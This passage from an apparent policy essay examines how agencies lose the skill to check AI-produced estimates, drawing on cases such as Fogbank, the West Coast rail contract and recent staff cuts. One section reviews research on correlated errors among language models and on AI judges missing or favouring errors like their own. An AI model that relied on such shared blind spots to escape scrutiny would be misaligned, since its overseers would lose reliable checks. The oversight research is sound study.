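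The second experiment fixed this by giving everyone an unaided test at the start. Among the 585 people analyzed, the gap shrank, with people who had used AI solving 71% of the final problems and people without it solving 77%. Those who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people without AI.

Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, so the people who got answers from the AI had either missed the practice that the others were getting or become less willing to work through a problem. They skipped more of the final problems, which suggests that reduced effort was at least part of the cause. But participants were paid the same however many problems they got right, so they had no financial reason to persist. A forecaster who suspects an error in a flood warning has much stronger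 reasons to keep working.

### Does this apply to people who check models?

No study seems to have measured skill loss among epidemiologists, orbit analysts, weather forecasters or grid engineers who work with AI, so any conclusion about them has to be inferred from findings on similar tasks.

Finding a mistake in a model is much more like debugging a program or working out which instrument is wrong than spotting a polyp on a moving image. The programmers did worst at debugging, and the pilots did worst at working out which instrument was wrong. Practice seems to help with this kind of work too, since Bracher and Funk's forecasting experience helped them find the leak in Google's epidemic forecasts.

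Most modelers, however, have more time than a pilot, and Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure. An analyst who has forgotten how to weight telescope measurements can look it up or ask a colleague. The asteroid centers had days to compare their results for 2024 YR4, but a grid operator may have only minutes. Operators in manually run plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, and someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has no chance to do that.

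Feedback also differs between fields. Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right, so they have many chances to keep their judgment sharp if they still make their own forecasts. Grid engineers rarely see their network come close to collapse, so by Bainbridge's reasoning, their knowledge of how it would behave then should be the most fragile.

Some loss of skill would do no harm. A checker can notice that an observatory's clock was wrong without computing an asteroid's orbit by hand. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz, partly because they expect remembering syntax to matter less as AI tools spread. But a checker needs to know which values are plausible, which inputs most affect the result and where errors usually come from. It is less clear whether people can learn these things without having built a model.

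Today's senior modelers mostly did learn that way, so testing them now could give a reassuring result that is little evidence of how their successors will perform. A whole team can also disappear while each of its members is still competent. Testing is also hard because it requires many cases. Suppose an agency plants errors in old forecasts and its analysts find 80% of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a later fall to 60% with a two-sided 5% test, the agency would need about 80 planted errors in the first round and another 80 in the second, even if every result were independent. A center with four analysts would have to give each of them about 20 cases per round. Several agencies could pool their results if they used similar cases.

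### How much practice is enough?

Mental skills seem to need practice more often than manual ones. American aviation rules reflect this, according to Casner and colleagues. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months of inactivity.

How often an epidemiologist should build a forecast without AI to stay competent is unknown, and neither those limits nor the four-month experiment is enough to determine it. Mengelkoch and colleagues' pilots stopped flying completely, while a modeler who supervises AI still sees forecasts every day. A single test after four months also cannot show whether the pilots lost most of their skill in the first few weeks or near the end.

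The kind of practice matters as well as the amount. In the simulator, pilots whose airlines had them practice with puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that airline training repeats a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had already pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. She recommended teaching general strategies for diagnosis and training people on rare events that the trainer knows about but they do not. In a scheduled drill, a modeler could trace an error through an old forecast without knowing whether it lies in the data, the code or the assumptions.

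Experts can get some of the practice on the job. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or use a simulator where that was impractical. The simulator can be quite crude for learning how the process behaves, and only training for fast, accurate reactions needs a realistic one. A simple epidemic or river model on a laptop may therefore be enough to maintain the intuition of analysts at forecasting agencies.

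Following the machine's work closely might also help. The pilots whose minds wandered more during the simulator session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more trouble with the failed airspeed indicators (0.76). The study had only 16 pilots, so it does not show that paying attention preserves skill, and Casner and colleagues doubt that people can keep their minds on a system that seldom fails. Analysts would have a more active role if they wrote down their own estimates before seeing the AI's. They would get practice each time, and the agency would have a record of how good their unaided judgment still was.

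## How do institutions lose the ability to reproduce an estimate?

An agency can employ capable people and still be unable to reproduce its own estimate. Suppose three hydrologists built a flood agency's river model. One has retired and another has moved to the budget office. The third remembers that they adjusted the model for a leaking reservoir, but not how, and nobody at the agency can rebuild the forecast.

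| What happens | What the agency still has | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists retire or change jobs | The code and its past results | Explain why the model treats some cases differently |
| An outside firm takes over the work | Reports and a contract | Judge whether the firm's answer is right |
| A budget cut removes the second analyst | The main forecast | Produce a separate estimate to compare with it |
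| Nobody writes the method down | People who know it, for now | Repeat the work after they leave |
| A supplier keeps its model closed | The numbers | Rerun an old forecast or test a different input |

### Fogbank

Fogbank is a secret material in some American nuclear warheads, including the submarine-launched W76. The United States made it in the 1980s, stopped in the 1990s and dismantled the plant, keeping only a small pilot line. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a program to extend the W76's life and needed more Fogbank. By then, according to the Government Accountability Office's report *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the NNSA had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left.

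NNSA knew this was one of the program's biggest risks and planned three precautions, but carried out none of them fully:

- **A new plant, ready by March 2005.** This would have left two years to relearn the process. The plant opened about a year late. The site had not built a new manufacturing facility for 30 years, NNSA and its contractor disagreed about safety rules, and the manager of the warhead program had no authority over construction.
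- **Practice on the pilot line.** Staff used it from 2000 to 2003, until NNSA moved the money to other weapons. When work resumed in 2004, they discovered that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product.
- **A substitute material.** NNSA dropped this idea early on, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again. Its own review of an earlier warhead program had called assumptions such as "we did it before so we can do it again" often wrong.

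In March 2007, NNSA found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came out in September 2008, a year late. The extra cost was $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

In a reply reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied forgetting the recipe but admitted that retirements had made rebuilding harder. It also said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. The Center read the audit as evidence of bad management, not of missing expertise. The two explanations are compatible. NNSA needed two years of practice because it had lost the knowledge, and poor management used up half of that time.

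Better records might not have been enough, because the original workers may have depended on an impurity they did not know about and so could not have recorded. Historic Mysteries, a popular history site, reports that modern cleaning methods removed an impurity that the material turned out to need. That is a weak source, but NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, which comments on an article from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, also points to an impurity.

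### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

In a chapter of *Knowing Machines* (1996), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue more broadly that designing nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge, the judgment and practical skill that people pick up by working with others and cannot fully put into words. If a country stopped designing and making weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, later designers would have to reinvent much of the work because the surviving documents would not be enough.

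By early 1943, physicists understood the idea of an atomic bomb well, and the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000, largely because practical tasks proved harder than they had looked. The Soviet Union and Britain later set out to copy an American design, but MacKenzie and Spinardi found that both programs looked more like reinvention than copying. Their evidence also includes interviews with nearly fifty current and former laboratory staff, which covered only unclassified matters.

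MacKenzie and Spinardi call this evidence strong but not conclusive. They concede that later programs benefit from knowing how hard the task is, and that some of the skills can come from other industries. Their argument also offers hope to supporters of disarmament. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the factors that make disarmament harder to reverse.

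A forecasting program is easier to preserve than a manufacturing process, because code can be copied exactly. But code seldom records the reasons for the choices built into it. When the asteroid centers disagreed about 2024 YR4, they disagreed about which measurements to trust and how much. A successor with only the program could repeat those choices without being able to defend or correct them. Institutions will therefore probably lose the ability to judge an estimate before they lose the ability to rerun it.

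During the audit of the warhead programs, Air Force officials told GAO that the officer assigned to oversee NNSA's work on the B61 bomb for the Air Force lacked the technical and managerial expertise for the job. The Air Force did not object to missing tests until NNSA had finished most of its testing and was preparing for full production. The Air Force had access and a formal role, but nobody in that role who could tell that something was wrong.

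### The West Coast rail contract

In August 2012, Britain's Department for Transport announced that FirstGroup would take over the West Coast trains between London and Scotland from Virgin. On October 3 it canceled the decision because of errors in the competition. UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition* puts the direct cost to taxpayers at £50 million or more.

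The errors concerned the size of a loan. A train operator might walk away from its contract in a recession, so the department wanted a risky bidder's parent company to promise to lend it extra money. A model ran each bid through 500 economic scenarios and was supposed to find the loan size that would keep the chance of default to 4.4%. The *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* describes two main faults in how officials used the model.

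The model's outputs were in 2010 prices, but officials read them as if they already included later inflation, so they understated the loans by nearly 50%.

The model also assumed a weaker link between revenue and GDP than the guidance to bidders did. Its elasticity was 1.4, meaning that revenue changes in line with GDP raised to the power 1.4, while the guidance used 1.8. If GDP falls by 5%, revenue falls by 6.9% under the model's figure (1 − 0.95^1.4) and by 8.8% under the guidance's. A train operator's profit is what remains after large costs, so even a small difference in revenue can change it substantially. With 1.8 in the model, some loans would have had to be two to three times as large as those the department requested. With the loans it did request, the chance of default could have been about 30%.

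The officials who set the loans did not follow the model, so correcting it would not have fixed the competition. A committee used its own judgment to set the loans at £190 million for FirstGroup and £40 million for Virgin, although the published guidance said the amounts would come from the model. Laidlaw found that the committee had treated the bidders inconsistently.

Bidders could not check the calculation either. Senior officials knew that sharing the model would risk a legal challenge because of how it was built, so the department gave bidders a simplified table instead. The department had calibrated the table with the same model, so both contained the same price error and comparing them would not have revealed it.

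People outside the department raised concerns in time. The department's external lawyers warned of a possible problem within days of the committee's meeting. Five days before the announcement, Virgin submitted a critical report by a finance firm. An official gave that report a "high level review" and told the minister that it raised no significant issues. The minister never received an accurate account of how the committee had set the loans.

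Laidlaw blamed a combination of factors, including unclear responsibilities, a government spending review that had overstretched the department, and pressure to finish on time despite warnings from quality reviewers. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) also found stretched resources and inadequate quality assurance. In newspaper coverage of that audit, Odell and Pickard's *Cuts blamed for West Coast rail fiasco* (2012) led with staff cuts and rushed policy, while The Herald led with the high turnover of senior staff. Nobody has shown how much each factor contributed.

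### What later audits found

The government responded with a review of its important models, led by Nick Macpherson of the Treasury. Several of the eight recommendations in HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) would make a department less dependent on particular people's memories. Each critical model should have one senior owner throughout its life, specialist staff to develop and check it, and clear documentation. If a deadline leaves no time for proper checks, the department should say so openly. The review also praised a department whose modelers met regularly to discuss errors, each bringing an example and explaining what had gone wrong.

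The reforms helped. In 2015, auditors found that the Department for Transport had "largely addressed" its problems in managing rail competitions (Brecknell, 2015, *National Audit Office*). A government working group found that every department had improved its checks.

The National Audit Office's wider 2022 audit, which found analysts checking models built by their own teammates, also examined the documentation of 12 models in four departments. Some were well documented, but others lacked technical guides, records of past checks or a written plan for who would take over. These gaps leave an agency in the same position as the flood agency above.

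Outsiders often could not find out which models existed. Only nine of 17 departments had published lists of their critical models since the 2013 review, and only four had updated them since January 2017. The auditors found no public information about 45 of the 75 models they sampled. The government body meant to support better analysis had prepared a bid for £4.9 million in 2021–22, but its funding stayed at £1.3 million. Governments can evidently write sound rules quickly after a scandal, but keeping the records those rules require takes staff and money every year.

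### Staff losses at American agencies since 2025

The CDC had 13,674 employees in January 2025, according to its former chief science officer, Debra Houry. In April, the Department of Health and Human Services dismissed about 2,400 of them. It later reinstated roughly 20% of those dismissed, including laboratory staff and scientists who worked on lead poisoning, as CIDRAP's *CDC reinstates hundreds of workers* reports.

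Another round of layoff notices went out on October 10, this time to outbreak forecasters, disease investigators and data office staff, according to Goodman's *‘The damage is beyond repair’*. A day later, the CDC withdrew about 700 notices and left about 600 in place, according to BioSpace's *Chaos at CDC Continues as Hundreds Fired, Rehired*. Staff working on measles were among those who kept their jobs.

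It is unclear how many forecasters received notices or how many of those notices the CDC withdrew. Huang's *Months of tumult and waves of staff cuts take a toll* reports that the health department would not confirm which areas it had cut. Huang estimated in December that the CDC had effectively lost a quarter to a third of its staff. The agency kept publishing forecasts in 2026, but many of them come from outside teams, so this does not show that it still has enough modelers to check a forecast itself.

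The cuts also interrupted the measurements that forecasters need. OPB (2025) reported in June that health workers in Florida had been unable since late April to confirm new cases in a hepatitis C outbreak because the CDC's hepatitis laboratory was not working. By the time the CDC called staff back, some had moved away or taken other jobs, and at least one laboratory machine needed repair. Rehiring people fills positions faster than it rebuilds a working team, and the laboratory cannot go back and run the tests it missed.

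The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the Sentry asteroid system, announced in October 2025 that it would lay off about 550 people, or 11% of its workforce. Two rounds of layoffs in 2024 had affected more than 850 people, according to Astronomy's *NASA’s JPL lays off 550 employees* (2025). The laboratory said only that the 2025 cuts affected technical, business and support staff, so the totals do not show whether it lost anyone who calculates asteroid orbits. Losing even one or two such people could matter to other countries, because ESA's system also depends on JPL's work.

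The National Weather Service lost several hundred people in early 2025 through dismissals and early retirements. In March it announced it was suspending weather-balloon launches at Omaha, Nebraska, and Rapid City, South Dakota, because it was short of staff. Those losses at field offices do not show how many model developers left. But balloon readings help set the starting conditions for physics-based and learned forecasts, so fewer readings can weaken both.

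Officials and staff attributed the cuts to budgets and politics. An unnamed CDC official told Goodman that the administration had removed people whose data did not support its narrative. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had said he wanted to remove officials with conflicts of interest and political agendas, and President Trump linked the October firings to the government shutdown. JPL's director cited fiscal discipline and the need for a leaner organization. None of them said AI would take over the modelers' work, so these cuts are not evidence that agencies have replaced modelers with AI.

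### When a supplier owns the model

The Department for Transport had hired outside technical and legal advisers, but Laidlaw still held the department responsible for the flawed process. An agency that outsources work needs someone who can ask the firm the right questions and recognize a bad answer, even though the firm may have skills the agency lacks and do the work better.

A supplier's assurance can be hard to test even when it sounds precise. MacKenzie describes a small British company that licensed VIPER, a microchip developed at the Ministry of Defence whose design had supposedly been mathematically proved correct. Computer scientists in Cambridge and Texas sharply criticized the claim of proof, and sales fell far short of expectations. The company sued the ministry but ran out of money before the case was heard, so no court decided whether the proof was good enough.

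A closed AI model can also change or disappear. Suppose an agency buys flood forecasts from a company that replaces its model every year. The agency can compare each forecast with river gauges, but last year's record may be little help in judging this year's model. If an inquiry later asks why a forecast failed, only the company can rerun the old version, and the company may no longer have it.

ECMWF could test GraphCast and other outside models before its 2026 upgrade because it ran them itself. With a closed service, it would have had to ask each developer to run the test. An agency that buys only finished forecasts may also stop hiring people who can make them, and after a few years it may have nobody who can compare suppliers.

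### Could cheap AI estimates make cuts easier?

In the past, when an agency cut its forecasting team, the forecasts stopped and someone complained. If an AI service can supply similar numbers cheaply, the forecasts keep arriving, and it is much harder to notice that the agency has lost the ability to find mistakes in them.

A budget office might undervalue the ability to reproduce an estimate because its benefits are rarely visible. Suppose a checking team costs $2 million a year. Each year there is a 5% chance of a serious error that would cost $100 million, and the team would catch half of such errors. On average, the team saves 0.05 × 0.5 × $100 million = $2.5 million a year, which is more than it costs. But there is about a 78% chance (0.975¹⁰) that after ten years the office will have spent $20 million on a team that has caught no serious errors.

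The same arithmetic can also justify cutting the team. If a better AI model reduced the chance of a serious error to 2.5% a year, the team would save only $1.25 million on average, less than its cost. Before making the cut, an agency would need good evidence that the risk had fallen and would have to consider whether it also needed the same people for other work.

There is also a strong case that AI lets a small team do more. Google's ERA recreated epidemic models from short descriptions. An analyst could use a similar tool to rebuild an old model whose author has left, or to write the documentation that British auditors found missing. Better simulations also helped with Fogbank. Around 2000, the weapons laboratories' simulations could not show convincingly that a substitute would work, but by 2007 they had improved enough for NNSA to invest in one.

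An agency might therefore reasonably let a skill lapse and pay to rebuild it later if it can wait for the work. NNSA did recover its ability to make Fogbank, and keeping a plant open through the 1990s might have cost more than the $69 million overrun. The Navy could wait a year for its warheads by replacing aging parts in the old ones. But a flood agency that learns three days before a flood that nobody understands its model cannot wait for the skill to be rebuilt. AI may speed up the rebuilding, but somebody still has to be able to recognize a plausible answer. Before cutting a team, an agency could ask the people who would remain to reproduce one of last year's estimates without help from those due to leave.

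## When the AI is more accurate, who should check it?

Suppose an AI's forecasts of hospital admissions are typically off by 100 beds, and the epidemiologist who reviews them would typically be off by 200 working alone. If their errors are unrelated and the agency averages the two numbers, the typical error rises to about 112, by the arithmetic used earlier for pairs of models, so the review makes the forecast worse. Giving the epidemiologist's number a weight of one-fifth would cut the error to 89, but to choose that weight the agency would have to know how much better the AI is. An agency whose AI is clearly more accurate than its reviewer might therefore do best to use the AI's forecasts unadjusted.

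### When people and AI decide together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation, which puts different tasks on one scale.

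*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that combining people and AI improved performance by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but reduced it by 0.54 when the AI was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53), but again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). If results follow a normal curve, −0.35 puts the average combination at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's solo results.

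Only 171 comparisons included the AI working alone, and their results varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any one task. The test is also a little harsh, because researchers learn which performer was better from the same results they then compare, while an agency has to choose in advance. Still, the two reviews reached the same conclusion from almost entirely different studies.

People in companies have long adjusted computer forecasts. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analyzed about 147,000 product demand forecasts. Planners' changes improved accuracy for only just over half of the products, and Goodwin and Fildes add that reductions worked better than increases. By contrast, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a large field experiment in which human adjustments raised profits by 4.92% compared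 with full automation. But higher profits don't necessarily mean more accurate forecasts, and the people in that experiment changed the inputs to the calculation instead of overwriting the result.

In 2025, hurricane forecasters could see Google DeepMind's track forecasts before writing their own, and they also had mixed results. In the Atlantic, their forecasts were less accurate than DeepMind's three days ahead and slightly more accurate five days ahead.

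### AI against the best human forecasters

The objection is stronger if AI outperforms experts as well as ordinary participants in experiments. ForecastBench, a test run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A system from the company Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events.

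The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from those. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this method compares improving AI with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

A live contest avoids that problem. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, gives the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. The bots' score is negative if the professionals do better and zero if the teams tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals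 individually beat every bot in the summer, down from the nine that Metaculus counted in the spring.

Weak forecasters can also lower a group's score. In the summer contest, the score fell to −12.08 when Wilson combined forecasts from all 274 bots instead of just the best ten.

Most of these questions are about what will happen, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A government often needs a conditional forecast, such as how many people will need hospital care if schools stay open. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier and found it significantly worse at them. Researchers there expect gradual improvement and think AI is still behind the top superforecasters on them. To study cause and effect, they are using Freeciv, a strategy game they can replay from a saved position with one thing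 changed.

People and AI can also make the same mistake. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, meaning one of a famous set of mathematical questions. AI solved one by November. Comparing the two groups' forecasts would not have revealed the error, because they agreed. One such miss proves little, but Alexander says that both groups have underestimated AI progress every year.

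### Adjusting, finding faults and judging fit

Almost all of this evidence is about the accuracy of a final answer. Checking an estimate can involve three jobs, and only one requires the checker to produce a better number.

| Job | Question for the checker | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the number | Would another figure be closer to the truth? | Hundreds of experiments, in which people often make a better AI's answer worse |
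| Finding a fault | Is there a mistake in the data, code or method? | Mostly individual cases, with few controlled tests |
| Judging fit | Does this case involve something the model leaves out? | A few field studies, mostly far from disaster forecasting |

The objection is largely right about adjusting forecasts. A reviewer who just feels that an accurate forecast is too high should usually leave it alone. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, a chapter in an online forecasting textbook, advises people to change a forecast only when they have important information that the model lacks, and warns that small adjustments tend to reduce accuracy.

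How people work with the AI may matter too. The pilot study *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) used an error score based on the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. People forecasting alone scored 14.7, the best AI models 4.6, and a prediction market 3.5. People who worked with AI in a style the study calls "cyborg" did at least as well as the market, while those who mainly delegated to the AI or validated its answers did much worse. The cyborgs also scored higher on intellectual humility, so the difference may come from the people rather than the method.

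A checker can be a worse forecaster than the AI and still notice that a file has the wrong date, because finding faults takes different skills from forecasting. Bracher and Funk discovered that Google's system had used corrected data without having to forecast epidemics better than it did. A 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues offers some indirect support for separating forecasting from checking. It found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. That comparison was exploratory, though, and the experiments may have differed in other ways.

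Judging fit means asking whether the model applies to the case. Suppose engineers opened a dam upstream last night, and the river model has no information about it. A hydrologist who knows this has good reason to doubt the forecast, however accurate the model has been on ordinary days.

The best field evidence on this job comes from college advising. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) studied advisers at Georgia State University who worked with an algorithm's predictions. In about two-thirds of their interventions, the advisers plausibly used information the algorithm lacked, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). That shows people often have relevant extra knowledge, but not that they used it well every time. Anyone who dislikes a forecast can claim that the case is special, but asking for a specific fact, such as the open dam, gives others something to verify.

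### How much does a warning from a checker mean?

Even a good fault-finder will raise many false alarms if serious mistakes are rare. Suppose 2% of an AI's estimates are badly wrong, and a checker flags 60% of those and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 estimates, 200 are badly wrong, and the checker flags 120 of them. The checker also flags 490 of the 9,800 sound estimates. The chance that a flagged estimate is badly wrong is

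120 ÷ (120 + 490) ≈ 20%

If the agency replaced every flagged number with the checker's own, it would discard about four sound estimates for every bad one. That could still be worthwhile if missing an error would do far more harm than making a needless change. When there is time, though, the agency should investigate a flagged number before deciding whether to replace it.

The inquiry can be short. Suppose a second test catches 90% of the bad estimates that reach it and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones. It would reject about 108 bad estimates and 25 sound ones from the 610 flagged. About four in five estimates that fail both checks would be badly wrong. This works only if whatever caused the first checker's false alarms does not also make the second test reject sound estimates.

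The table shows what happens when one part of the original example changes.

| Situation | Share of estimates badly wrong | Bad estimates flagged | Sound estimates flagged | Chance that a flagged estimate is badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2% | 60% | 5% | 20% |
| Shared data halve the catch rate | 2% | 30% | 5% | 11% |
| The AI makes fewer mistakes | 0.5% | 60% | 5% | 6% |
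| The checker catches every mistake | 2% | 100% | 5% | 29% |
| The checker raises fewer false alarms | 2% | 60% | 1% | 55% |

In the second row, the AI and the checker rely on the same data, so some errors in the data mislead both. The checker misses 140 bad estimates instead of 80, and its warnings are less reliable.

The third row shows how a more accurate AI makes checking harder. The checker is as good as before but now raises about 17 false alarms for each real mistake. After a few months, staff may stop taking flags seriously, which adds to the overreliance on automation discussed earlier. Reducing false alarms makes flags much more believable, as the last row shows, but only a higher catch rate lets fewer mistakes through.

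### Can a second AI do the checking?

An AI checker could examine every estimate, including the thousands that people would not have time to review. It would be less useful if it made the same mistakes as the AI that produced the estimates.

Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard with 349 models and more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

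Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. When they had models judge other models' answers, the judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Kim and colleagues describe the simplest way this happens: a judge marks a wrong answer as right because it would have given the same one.

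Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. When three Gemini models were added, the six judges were equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones.

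Adding five weaker open models raised that number to 3.8, because their errors were almost unrelated to those of the leading models. But the weaker models were wrong about a third of the time, so most of their objections to a leading model would be false alarms. A vote of all eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

A majority vote among models can also reject the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

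Numerical estimates are closer to what an agency would want checked. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models for rough estimates of quantities. Averaging thirty answers from the same model typically cut the error by only 1.7%. Different models also tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 after the researchers corrected for a general tendency to overestimate small numbers and underestimate large ones. Three rounds of debate made a team's answers 93% less spread out but left the shared error unchanged. An official who saw the answers converge could easily have taken that as a sign of accuracy. These were fairly small models, so the figures may not hold for the strongest systems.

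*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, among three older models' errors on 568 yes-or-no forecasts. Part of that correlation comes from the outcomes, since two forecasters who give every event a 50% chance make identical errors even if they share no information. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but those come from other research and may not be comparable.

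Testing models in pairs may miss the most dangerous failures, in which every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. An agency that relied on the correlations between pairs of models would have expected only 2.3%, although 17 is a small number of failures.

Vaccaro and colleagues faced this difficulty in their own review, because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. They checked 30 papers by hand at each stage and had an agent from a different model family check more papers. The agents agreed well, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different families can make similar errors, and they call for larger independent audits.

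Most of these experiments tested whether a second model gave the same answer or verdict, not whether it could find a fault in an estimate when given the data and code behind it. An AI auditor with those files might do much better, because it could run tests instead of relying on what it had learned in training.

### Results that are easy to verify

A second AI is most useful when it produces something that people or ordinary software can test. An analyst could ask an AI to rewrite an epidemic model from its description, then run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results at each step. If the infection counts first differ on day 12, someone can examine the code that runs at that step. Agencies seldom did this because it took a programmer weeks, but with AI they could do it routinely.

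Agreement between the two versions is weaker evidence. Ron and colleagues found that programs written by different coding agents often fail on the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors were independent. It also points out that checkers working from the same specification cannot catch errors in it. If the description of the epidemic model leaves out immunity, every version will too.

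Some results can come with a certificate, which is extra information that makes an answer easy to verify even if it was hard to find. Suppose an AI calculates that at most 7,000 cars an hour can leave a city before a flood. It supplies two things:

- **A traffic plan that moves 7,000 cars an hour.** A simple program can add up the cars on each road and confirm that none exceeds its capacity. This proves that at least 7,000 can leave.
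- **A list of three bridges that can carry 3,000, 2,500 and 1,500 cars an hour.** The program confirms that closing all three would cut every route out of the city. This proves that no plan can move more than 7,000.

Verifying the best plan takes little more than addition, even though finding it among thousands of roads may take sophisticated software. People can therefore check it without trusting the AI or asking whether a second AI would make the same mistake.

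Asteroid centers could use the same idea. If one center's system lists a possible impact that another's has missed, the first center can supply an orbit that hits Earth. The other can calculate whether that orbit fits the measurements and leads to an impact. That would settle whether the impact is possible, though not how probable it is. A claim that no impact is possible is much harder to certify, because it covers every orbit in the uncertainty region.

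For mathematics in general, proof checkers such as Lean do this job. The author writes each step in a formal language. The program accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Readers still have to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem means what they think it means, but they don't have to follow the argument.

A forecast also makes claims about the world, which those rules do not cover. The proofs about grid models have the same limit. A proof could show that a city will run out of hospital beds in three weeks if each infected person infects 2.4 others and a stated share of them need a bed, but not that 2.4 is the right number. When a forecast gives a 30% chance of a flood, a proof can confirm that 30% follows from the model, but only a record of forecasts and floods can show whether such probabilities are reliable.

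In the evacuation example, the program takes each bridge's capacity as given, so the person best placed to find a mistake in those figures may know nothing about traffic models. An engineer who inspected the bridges that morning might report that the smallest one is closed. That would lower the limit to 5,500 cars an hour or less, and the AI would have to produce a new plan for the program to verify.

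## Which institutions pay for a second, independent analysis?

A few institutions pay a second group of experts to calculate what another group has already calculated. In the United States, the two laboratories that design nuclear warheads assess each other's weapons, the nuclear regulator runs its own reactor simulations, and the Federal Reserve estimates what large banks would lose in a severe recession. In Britain, public auditors have rebuilt a government tax model from scratch.

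Asteroid centers can test their estimates against new observations, and forecast hubs can test theirs against hospital counts. The weapons laboratories and the nuclear regulator mostly study events that have not happened, so a second calculation is often one of the best tests they have.

### Two laboratories that assess each other's warheads

Until 1992, the United States could find out whether a warhead worked by exploding one. Since then, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California have relied on old test records, experiments without a nuclear explosion, and computer simulations. Livermore learned early that checking its own work had limits. Paul Peercy, who co-chaired a study of peer review at the laboratories, testified in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Academies Study on Peer Review and Design Competition* (2016) that Livermore's first three tests failed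 and that the laboratories reviewed each other's designs much more afterward.

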